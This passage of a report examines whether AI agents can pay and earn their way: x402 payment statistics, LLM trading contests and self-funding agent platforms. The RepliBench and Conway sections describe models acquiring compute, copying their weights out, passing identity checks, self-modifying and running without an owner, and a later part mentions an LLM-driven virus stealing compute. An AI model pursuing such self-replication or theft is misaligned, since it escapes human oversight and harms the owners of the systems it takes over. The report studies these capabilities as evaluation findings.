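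x402 has far fewer sellers than listings. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined Coinbase's catalogue of x402 services in June 2026. The catalogue's 25,163 listings on Base used only 811 payment addresses, and two mass-produced sets made up 77% of the listings. Of those addresses, 624 had ever received a payment and 249 had received at least $10. The researchers also sent one request to each of the 910 websites behind the listings, and only 474 replied with a price.

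### What 1,000 one-cent calls cost

A thousand calls at one cent each bring the seller $10. Coinbase charges nothing for the first 1,000 on-chain transactions each month and $0.001 for each one after that. PayAI, a rival facilitator, charges the same fee after 10,000 free payments a month, according to its *Facilitator Pricing*.

The network fee is extra, though the facilitator normally pays it. Ling and colleagues estimate that all the x402 payments they counted on Base cost $355,583 in network fees, or about 0.26 cents each. A second estimate, from a broader sample of months, is 0.10 cents each. Reppel and colleagues had advertised a fee of less than 0.01 cents.

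For cards, Jin and colleagues give the payment company Stripe's standard US online rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents.

| How the seller collects $10 | Facilitator or card fee | Network fee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 x402 payments within the free allowance | $0 | $1.05–2.60 | $1.05–2.60 |
| 1,000 x402 payments after the allowance | $1.00 | $1.05–2.60 | $2.05–3.60 |
| 1,000 card payments | $300.29 | none | $300.29 |
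| One $10 card payment for prepaid credit | $0.59 | none | $0.59 |

Selling something for one cent by card loses money, since the fee is 30 times the price. But x402's supporters usually leave prepaid credit out of their comparison. A customer who expects to make 1,000 API calls to one company can buy $10 of credit in advance and pay less in fees than with x402.

x402 does better when the buyer spreads its money around. If the same 1,000 calls go to ten sellers, ten $1 card payments cost $3.29 in fees, about the same as x402 after the allowance. With 100 sellers the card fees rise to $30.29, and few sellers would accept a ten-cent card payment in the first place. Coinbase also supports batches, in which many small purchases share one settlement and one fee.

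### Counting the payments

Published totals for x402 payments vary widely. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* notes that an x402 payment looks the same on the blockchain as any other authorised USDC transfer. Analysts therefore count the transfers that known facilitators submit, but they differ on which facilitators and blockchains to include and which transfers to exclude.

Totals for roughly the first year of x402 vary widely. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives an adjusted value of $15.0 million. TFTC, a Bitcoin news site, reports that Coinbase's own figure was $50 million. The blockchain security company OpenZeppelin (2026) cites an estimate of $73 million from the trading firm Keyrock. Monthly figures also vary. a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* compares a widely reported $24 million for one 30-day period with about $3 million in blockchain data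 for the same days.

The table also includes counts from Dune, a blockchain data company, and from *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the investigations firm TRM Labs.

| Period | Coverage | Payments | Value | Paying addresses | Receiving addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Ethereum-type blockchains (Dune) | 3.6 million | $3.9 million | not given | not given |
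| May 2025 to April 2026 | Adjusted total (Visa) | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | not given | not given |
| 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 | Base (Ling and colleagues) | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | 491,587 | 116,781 |
| 30 days to 3 August 2026 | Base (Jin and colleagues) | 11.6 million | $639,049 | 16,892 | 84,314 |
| May 2025 to September 2026 | Base, Solana and Polygon (Hodge) | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | not given | not given |

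In the summer of 2026 the average payment was 5.5 cents, and the average paying address spent about $38 in a month. Jin and colleagues call the receiving addresses sellers and describe a broad market with five sellers for every buyer. That description is hard to reconcile with a catalogue that led to 811 payment addresses. Receiving addresses are free to create, and one business, or one person sending money among their own addresses, can use thousands.

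The newest counts date from October 2026. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) cites a count by the analytics company Chainalysis of more than 138 million payments on Base, 87% of them below ten cents. This total barely exceeds what Ling and colleagues had counted by June, so Chainalysis probably uses a narrower definition. *What is the latest verifiable floor for x402 settlement activity?* (x402intel, 2026) counts only money it can trace to a seller in a catalogue, and reports $32,900 in 30 days, from 5,620 buyers to 1,521 sellers. The tracker is little known, and its figure is a minimum because it covers about 30% of calls.

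### The surge of late 2025

Nearly four-fifths of the payments that Ling and colleagues counted took place in November and December 2025. The rise began on 25 October with a memecoin named PING. People had to make small USDC payments through x402 to get newly created PING tokens, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone*. The number of daily payments jumped by almost 1.5 million. Gilbert, a reporter for DL News, found close to a million payments worth a total of $1.1 million in one week that autumn. The average payment was just over a dollar, which is a plausible amount to gamble on a new token and far more than most data services charge per call.

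The speculators used many addresses. In October, 175,234 addresses made about 23 payments each. In November, payments rose to 64.3 million while the number of paying addresses fell to 118,764, and by January it had fallen to 14,581.

Three wallets accounted for much of the difference. From 13 November they sent USDC to themselves 27.1 million times, which was about 42% of November's payments. They had received their first funds from two exchanges, and all three stopped within the same two seconds on 28 November. Two other operators, lnpay and t54, produced most of a further rise in December.

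To measure how much of the total was of this kind, Ling and colleagues traced where each payer's money came from and where the recipient sent it. They grouped addresses that shared an unusual source of funds or had matching patterns in the address itself, then sorted every payment by whether it went outside the payer's group.

| Where the money went | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
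| To the payer itself, or round a completely closed group | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| To another address in the payer's group | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| To an address outside any group they identified | 15.0% | 29.1% |

lnpay shows what the middle row looks like. Its 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to one address. That address received $415,765 in total and returned 98% of it to the account that had funded the wallets. Only about $6,900 failed to come back.

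The researchers do not accuse lnpay of faking its business. A company that holds its customers' money in its own wallets might produce a similar pattern when it records real sales, and the blockchain cannot show whether anyone received a service. Still, payments inside such a group are not evidence of independent customers. Even when the researchers gave the benefit of the doubt to every group based on a single kind of evidence, payments inside linked groups or closed loops made up 72% of the total.

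Inflating the payment count could benefit a project, because public websites rank x402 services by number of payments and some projects promote their tokens with the same figure. Facilitators paid the network fees, so a payment to oneself cost nothing. On 1 January 2026 the largest facilitator began to charge per payment, and the daily count fell by about 684,000, the largest lasting drop in the series. Operators were also shutting down their wallets around then, so the fee may not explain all of the drop. At a fee of $0.001 per payment, the three wallets' payments to themselves would have cost about $27,000.

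Activity has recovered since then, but one customer can still greatly affect the number of payments. On 9 June 2026 a single address started paying another, and the daily number of payments rose by about 395,000. Jin and colleagues found an average of 388,000 payments a day on Base in the month to early August. If the two addresses were still active then, they could account for most of those payments.

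### How much of it comes from agents

Even a payment to a real seller may come from an ordinary script, which leaves the same record as an agent. To estimate the agents' share, Hodge started with $52.7 million of payments and removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million, about half. A loose test counted payers as agents if their payments averaged less than a dollar and varied from one purchase to the next. A strict test also required them to keep up this pattern for months, and either to appear in a public register of agents or to pay more than one seller. Agents accounted for 0.6% of the remaining value under the strict test and 7.5% under the loose one, or about $150,000 and $1.9 million since May 2025.

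Varying payment amounts are a weak sign of an agent. A model that always calls the same data service at a fixed price would fail the test, as Hodge acknowledges, and a simple script that pays several different prices could pass it. The range is still useful because even its upper end is a small share of the $52.7 million.

Ling and colleagues measured how strongly each payer's activity followed a daily rhythm, on a scale where zero means the same rate at all hours. The median was 0.08 for wallets that paid themselves or moved money around closed groups, and 0.79 for payers of services in the catalogue. Much of the independent demand therefore seems to come from software that people start while they are awake, and less from agents that run day and night.

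Chainalysis sees signs of regular use. Grigera Naón reports that the median wallet took 73 days to make its first payment in late 2025 and 18 minutes by the third quarter of 2026, and that about 90% of the active wallets Chainalysis examined received more money within 30 days. Developers who give agents a working budget would produce this pattern, but so would an operator who moves money in a circle. In one group that Ling and colleagues traced, the money returned to the operator 16 seconds after the operator funded a payer.

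Most of a16z crypto's examples of what genuine customers buy are tools for developers. Firecrawl charges one cent to collect data from a web page, Browserbase rents out browser sessions, and Freepik generates images. All three also take cards, and their customers use x402 mainly to try a tool without a subscription.

### AP2, ERC-8004 and the card companies

x402 moves money from a buyer to a seller, but the seller learns only that someone with the right key signed. Other systems supply what it leaves out, or do the same job with other kinds of money.

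| System | Main backers | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Google | Evidence that a user authorised the agent's purchase |
| ERC-8004 | Ethereum developers | A public register of agents, with feedback on them |
| ACP | OpenAI and Stripe | Purchases from shops inside a conversation with an assistant |
| MPP | Stripe and Tempo, a payments blockchain | Running payments under a spending limit, in stablecoins or by card |

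AP2 matters most when an agent spends a person's money. If someone tells an agent to buy shoes for under $100 and it orders a $400 pair, the x402 signature would still look valid, but AP2's record of what the user authorised would show the mistake. The two can be used together. According to BlockEden.xyz, Google has published an extension that adds x402 payments to its protocol for communication between agents.

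Sellers and agents could use ERC-8004 to look each other up before dealing, but it does not move money. Jin and colleagues found that it held 386,665 registrations on 26 blockchains by August 2026. BNB Smart Chain had 62% of the registrations but 2% of the feedback, while Base had about 11% of the registrations and 79% of the feedback. Allen and colleagues point out that the descriptions are the agents' own claims, and that storing a claim on a blockchain does not make it accurate. Even a good new agent is at a disadvantage if it has no feedback.

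OpenAI and Stripe's ACP is for people who ask an assistant to find and buy something. It is unrelated to Virtuals' Agent Commerce Protocol, which has the same initials.

MPP is the closest rival to x402. With MPP, an agent authorises a maximum amount at the start of a session and then makes small payments without a blockchain transaction for each. Dune reports that Visa contributed a version for cards and, on the day MPP launched, released a tool that lets agents pay by card from a command line. According to Visa, MPP handled about $25,000 across 115,000 payments in its first few weeks in spring 2026.

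The companies behind these systems have not committed to just one. When the x402 foundation launched under the Linux Foundation in July 2026, its 40 members included Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google.

### Do agents need a blockchain to pay?

Reppel and colleagues argue that an AI agent cannot work by itself if it has to wait for a person at each new supplier. Card and bank payments require a person to open the account, set up a password for the software and approve the bill. Settlement also takes days, a customer can reverse a card payment for up to 120 days, and the fixed fee rules out small purchases.

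Allen and colleagues want stronger evidence that cryptocurrency serves agents better than centralised payment systems. A bank or card company could also let software pay without a person approving each payment, as a wallet does. Visa's command-line tool is an example. *APEX* (2026) adapts the exchange of a 402 reply and a payment to ordinary money. It uses a model of UPI, India's system for instant bank transfers, and checks each payment against the agent's spending rules before it is made.

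Allen and colleagues see promise in cryptocurrency's low fees and in its lack of a rule that a human must own the account. The case for low fees is only partly convincing, because prepaid credit or a session with a spending limit can also spread one fee over many small purchases. The case is strongest for an agent that buys a little from each of many unfamiliar sellers.

The ownership rule matters more, but only for agents without an operator. A developer with a credit card can open accounts with a dozen suppliers in an afternoon, and the agent can then use them for months. An agent without an operator could not open those accounts, but it could receive USDC and spend it through x402 with sellers that don't check who the buyer is. Hardly any such agents exist so far, which may be one reason the sums are so small.

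### When the issuer freezes the money

An agent that relies on USDC also depends on the coin's issuer, Circle. USDC and USDT, Tether's dollar stablecoin, are balances in smart contracts. Each contract keeps a list of blocked addresses and rejects any payment from them. The issuer can add an address to the list without the agent's key or the operator's help. After a freeze, the ledger still shows the agent's full balance and the agent can still produce valid signatures, but it cannot spend the coins. Allen and colleagues note that Circle and Tether freeze tokens in response to sanctions requests.

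Hodge found that 99.6% of the value paid through x402 was in USDC, so a freeze by the company that issues USDC would cut an agent off from almost every seller that uses the protocol. Sealing the agent's key in hardware, as Tee_hee's developers did, offers no protection, because the company can freeze the wallet without the key. Switching facilitators doesn't help either, because every facilitator relies on the same USDC contract.

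Most agents that buy web data are unlikely targets. An agent that accepts money from strangers takes a greater risk, because it cannot easily tell whether a customer's coins came from a theft or a sanctioned group, and investigators may trace those coins to its address.

The agent could keep its savings in ether or bitcoin, which no company can freeze in this way, and convert a little to USDC whenever it has bills to pay. If it held $1,000 in USDC and the rest in ether, a freeze would cost it at most $1,000. But the price of ether ranged from $1,736 to $4,349 during the nine months that Ling and colleagues studied. Ether worth $50,000 at the top of that range would be worth about $20,000 at the bottom.

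Moving USDC to a new address protects it only briefly, because the transfer is public and Circle, the issuer, can block the new address too. If Circle freezes coins by mistake, their operator can identify itself, explain where the money came from and go to court if necessary, but an agent that nobody legally owns has no one to do this for it.

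## Alpha Arena and RepliBench, two tests of whether agents can earn

Truth Terminal and ai16z were enriched by gifts and speculation, which another agent could not count on. Two tests from 2025 looked more directly at whether agents can earn money. Alpha Arena, a contest run by the start-up Nof1, gave six language models $10,000 each to trade with. RepliBench, a benchmark from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured the skills a model would need to copy itself to new computers, including the ability to get money and computing power.

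### How Alpha Arena worked

Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the first season, which ran from 17 October to 3 November 2025. The models traded on Hyperliquid, an exchange with its own public blockchain, so outsiders could check that each trade had happened.

The models could trade only perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies, including bitcoin and ether. A perpetual future is a contract that gains or loses value with a coin's price and never expires. Traders put up a deposit and can use leverage to take a position many times larger. They can also go short, or bet that the price will fall. If losses use up most of the deposit, the exchange closes the position.

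Every two or three minutes, Nof1's software sent each model recent prices and trading volumes, standard indicators calculated from them, and the state of its account. The models got no news and no record of their earlier decisions. Each response had to specify a coin and whether to buy, go short, hold or close. For a new position, it also gave the size, the leverage, a confidence score and an exit plan with prices for taking a profit and cutting a loss. The software then placed the order without human approval.

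Nof1 had already shaped how the agents traded. In early trials they traded so often, for such small gains, that fees dominated the results. Nof1 rewrote the prompt to require exit plans and encourage fewer, larger trades, and it introduced leverage. It also changed the price data to run from oldest to newest, because several models had read the original list backwards despite a note explaining the order.

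One trade shows what leverage does. On 19 October, Claude's output called for buying 0.62 bitcoin with 20 times leverage. At the entry price of $108,026, the position was worth almost $67,000, or six and a half times the whole account. Over the next 15 hours and 44 minutes, the model received new data 443 times, and each time its output was to keep the position. Bitcoin then reached the planned exit price of $111,000, for a profit before fees of

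0.62 × (111,000 − 108,026) ≈ $1,844

Bitcoin rose 2.8%, and the account gained 18%. If bitcoin had fallen to the planned stop at $106,361, the account would have lost about $1,030, or 10%.

### Two winners and four losers

Four of the six models lost money. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* and ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* list the same two winners but give different losses for the other four. ForkLog's article used standings posted by Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang. Protos reports trade counts and fees for only some of the models.

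| Model | Result (Protos) | Result (ForkLog) | Trades | Fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +$2,232 | +$2,231 | not given | $1,654 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +$489 | +$489 | not given | not given |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −$3,081 | −$4,201 | 38 | not given |
| Grok 4 | −$4,531 | −$5,792 | not given | not given |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −$5,671 | −$4,555 | 238 | $1,331 |
| GPT-5 | −$6,267 | −$5,874 | not given | not given |

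On either set of figures, the six accounts together lost between 28% and 30% of their $60,000. Each model made money on only 25–30% of its trades. Even Qwen, the winner, paid fees equal to 17% of its starting money in just over two weeks.

The ranking also depended on the closing date. On 27 October, Qwen and DeepSeek had both doubled their money, but a week later they had lost most of those gains.

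The next season, numbered 1.5, moved to US technology stocks. ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* (2025) gives the total stake as $320,000. Eight models each entered four contests with $10,000 per contest, according to a Bloomberg story carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026). In one contest the models had to trade defensively, and in another they received information about their rivals' performance. After two weeks, the models had lost about a third of the money, and only six of the 32 accounts had made a profit. Given the same prompt, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418.

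In May 2026 Nof1 was preparing a second season, with web search, more data and more time for the models to reason. Azhang did not yet expect a model to make money without a great deal of supporting software.

### Luck, skill and borrowed exposure

Qwen's 22% gain could easily have been luck. Suppose an account holds a position five times its own size and the coin typically moves 2% a day. The account then moves about 10% a day. If the daily moves are random, the typical gain or loss over 17 days is about

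10% × √17 ≈ 41%

which is nearly twice what Qwen made.

A contest with several agents will usually have at least one that makes a profit, even if none of them has any skill. If six agents each had a 30% chance of ending in profit, and their results were independent, the chance of at least one profit would be 88% (1 − 0.7⁶). ThinkAdvisor reports that the blog Flat Circle followed 11 such contests. Each had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two.

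Qwen also led a contest that the University of Hong Kong started in April 2026. Ten trading agents began with $100,000 each, and Qwen had the highest return after six weeks. Its two first places are some evidence of skill, but Nof1 had found that Qwen consistently took the largest positions, and a trader who takes big risks is more likely to finish first or last than a cautious one of equal skill.

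A return can also come from exposure, which means owning things that went up. An agent that buys bitcoin with leverage before a rally looks skilled, but a one-line script could have placed the same order. Separating skill from exposure takes many runs in different markets. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, ran six models 91 times through three periods of the US stock market: the 2020 crash and recovery, the falling market of 2022, and most of 2026. The software showed each headline only after it was published. In some runs it also hid company names and dates, so that a model could not easily use price movements it had learned in training.

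Two runs of the same model in the same period ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart, so one run of each was not enough to rank most of them. Wang then estimated how much of each return came from exposure to the market and to broad types of stock. The remainder, known as alpha, might reflect skill. No run's alpha was statistically distinguishable from zero, and the average alpha was −2.3% a year. The agents' individual trades did no better than random stocks from the same industry.

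In 2022, the market fell 18.6% and every model lost less than that on average, because the models kept more than half of their money in cash, not because they picked better stocks. In 2020, the agents cut stocks from 69% of the portfolio at the market's peak to 14% at the market's lowest point, then missed much of the recovery.

Even a year of trading is too short to detect moderate skill. Alpha measured over one year had a typical standard error of 7.2 percentage points, and a result normally has to be about twice its standard error to count as significant. If the error shrinks with the square root of time, an agent that really beat the market by 5% a year would need

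(2 × 7.2 / 5)² ≈ 8 years

to show it. Alpha Arena's first season lasted 17 days. Wang's models were small or mid-sized, however, so the study does not rule out skill in the strongest models of late 2026.

### Thousands of agents with other people's money

A larger test took place on Base in February and March 2026. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis et al., 2026) reports on 3,505 accounts that members of the public funded with real ether. For each account, a Qwen model traded 12 memecoins over 21 days, following the account owner's settings and instructions. Only 16.2% of the accounts ended in profit, and the median account kept about 49% of its value. Yet together the owners withdrew 92% of the ether they had deposited, so the larger accounts probably lost a smaller share.

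Fees made it hard to profit. Each swap cost 2.3%, so a token had to rise by 4.8% between purchase and sale for an agent to break even.

From June to August 2026, the same company ran agents on Hyperliquid, mostly with simulated money. In one four-day comparison, the agents made money on 41% of their completed trades, against 50% for human traders with similar accounts. Of the agents active that week, 15% were in profit, compared with 53% of the humans. The humans came from a leaderboard, which may have over-represented good traders. But the simulation made the agents' results look better, because it ignored the effect of their orders on prices.

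The agents' main weakness was risk management. They typically used fivefold leverage, whether a coin's price was stable or extremely volatile. More than 43% of their positions were up at least 3% at some point in the first day, yet about half of those closed at a loss. A stronger model might not have fixed this. When Barton and colleagues replayed 416 real situations with several leading models, they found no significant difference in decision quality.

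Agents were much better at following rules. In Wang's study, telling a model to hold 30% cash in uncertain markets reduced its share in stocks by 30 percentage points. Wang therefore recommends that builders supply the trading idea and let the agent carry it out. ai16z planned a similar division of work, in which its members would supply tips and its agent would trade on them.

### RepliBench and the identity check

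An agent needs computing power as well as money to keep running. RepliBench, which AISI published in April 2025, tests whether models can get both. It divides self-replication into four parts: obtaining resources, copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of a protected system, installing the copy on new computers, and keeping it running there.

RepliBench has 20 families of tasks, most of them with easier and harder versions. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 families, but on only nine for the hardest versions. Models could rent a server from a cloud company, but they had trouble with know-your-customer checks, in which a company verifies a new customer's identity, and with setting up copies of themselves that would keep running for a long time.

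Testing the parts separately is safer than letting a model try to spread, and it gives an earlier warning. But it can make a model seem closer to being able to do the whole task than it is. An agent that succeeds at each of ten steps 80% of the time would complete all ten only 11% of the time, unless it could notice a failure and try again.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers the five best models from the third quarter of 2025 and finds that several of the necessary abilities were improving, though only in controlled, simplified settings. BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* adds that the growing successes included passing identity checks. Identity checks, the obstacle that stood out in April, were therefore already a weaker barrier by the end of the year.

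Research in 2026 has gone further. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, describes a prototype computer virus from researchers at the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and other institutions. It uses a language model to break into computers, then runs the model on their graphics processors to find more targets. Such a program steals its computing power, so it needs no income and doesn't have to pass identity checks.

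Stealing money may also be easier for a model than earning it. In late 2025, Anthropic found that AI agents could exploit flaws in simulated copies of real smart contracts, and that these exploits would have been worth millions of dollars.

An honest agent has to find customers or live on its savings, and how hard that is depends on its bills.

### What a small agent would need each month

build or die's *AI Agents as On-Chain Micro-Startups* (2026) gives the costs on a platform of that name, where each agent has a wallet on Base and stops when its money runs out. In April 2026, a lightly active agent using Claude Haiku, a small and cheap model, cost $3 to $15 a month for its server and model calls. One that woke often and used a large model could cost $200 to $2,000.

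There are two simple ways to cover such a bill. The agent could live on the return from savings, here assumed to be 3.35% a year, the rate Coinbase quotes for USDC in its developers' wallets. For a $15 bill, the savings would have to be

15 × 12 / 0.0335 ≈ $5,400

Or the agent could sell data or a small service through x402 at one cent per request, which would take 1,500 sales a month.

| Monthly bill | Savings needed at 3.35% a year | One-cent sales needed each month |
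|---|---|---|
| $3 | $1,100 | 300 |
| $15 | $5,400 | 1,500 |
| $200 | $71,600 | 20,000 |
| $2,000 | $716,000 | 200,000 |

The sales figures leave out what each answer costs to produce. Coinbase's facilitator fee would raise the last two by about 11%.

Living off savings is by far the easier route for a cheap agent. If Andreessen's $50,000 gift to Truth Terminal were kept in USDC at this rate, the interest alone would cover nine agents with $15 monthly bills. Alternatively, an agent that costs $200 a month could spend the gift itself, which would last more than 20 years. Neither plan requires skill at trading or selling, but somebody has to provide the money first, and Coinbase can change the rate.

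Sales were much harder to find. Three of the platform's busiest sellers had each been running for 37 days:

| Agent | Spent | Paid requests | Income at one cent each | Share of costs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bridge-tracker | $6.96 | 32 | $0.32 | 4.6% |
| contract-reader | $5.88 | 20 | $0.20 | 3.4% |
| price-feed | $5.95 | 19 | $0.19 | 3.2% |

At that pace, bridge-tracker had less than one paying request a day and needed about 19.

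The eight agents that had spent the most did worse as a group. Each had a recorded deposit of $15 or slightly more, and for these three sellers the amount above $15 almost exactly matches their sales. If the same is true of the other five, the eight earned $1.02 in total, about 2% of the $51.73 they spent.

The wider market also provides little evidence that agents can earn. Jin and colleagues' totals for x402 on Base average $7.58 per receiving address in the month to early August 2026. That would cover the cost of running the cheapest agents, but the average is misleading because many x402 payments only move money between linked addresses.

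### Agents that had to pay or stop

build or die advertised that many of its agents earned money, which was true only in the sense that some received a few cents. build or die's *Live Bots* shows 14 running agents that had woken 10,906 times and answered 324 requests. At one cent a request, that is at most $3.24. If each waking cost about 1.6 cents, as it did for the eight agents above, they had spent roughly $170.

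The platform's showcase agent, theking, sold information about tokens. build or die's *Autonomous AI Agents with Real Budgets* reports that it received 49 paid requests in 26 days, earning 49 cents. All the requests came from other agents on the platform, whose money came mainly from their owners' deposits. Such trade can keep one agent running a little longer at another's expense, but the group as a whole still needs outside customers.

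By 12 May 2026, build or die's *The Graveyard* listed 66 agents that had stopped. Users had shut some of them down, so the list is not a count of business failures alone. One agent, base-bridge, woke 950 times before its budget ran out, and it reported in its final message that nobody had ever called its service. The platform's first season has since gone offline, so even an agent that had covered its costs would have lost its server.

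Another agent had a bigger budget but still earned little. *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, a blog post by samiopenlife, gives the finances of the AI agent that writes the blog. The $2,370 is exactly 79 days of the agent's $30 daily budget, so it is probably an allowance rather than a measured bill. The $50 came from one client, who paid for a software bot in the second week. According to the post, two publishing sites then closed the agent's accounts without giving a reason, and all of its bids on a job market for agents failed.

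The Automaton, a free template from the Conway project, takes the idea of self-support furthest. According to Bankless, the software checks the wallet's balance at regular intervals, cuts back when money is low and shuts down when the balance reaches zero. Conway also runs a market where agents can rent Linux servers without a person opening an account. TBPN Digest (2026) reports that Conway's founder, Sigil Wen, designed the system so that an agent can pay for servers, website addresses and model calls with stablecoins. The template also lets the agent rewrite its own code.

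Conway removes the identity check that models struggled with in RepliBench, at least for its own servers, but an Automaton still has to find customers. No public count shows how many have covered their costs. Blockchain records alone could not provide one, because a customer's payment looks the same as a top-up from the owner. Spore.fun's original agent had a healthy balance in 2025, but that came from traders' interest in its memecoin.

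None of the 2026 self-funding agents with published accounts covered its costs without a subsidy. Ethy AI on Virtuals is still the best evidence that an agent can do so. It collects fees whether or not its users profit, so it does not need the trading skill that Alpha Arena tested.
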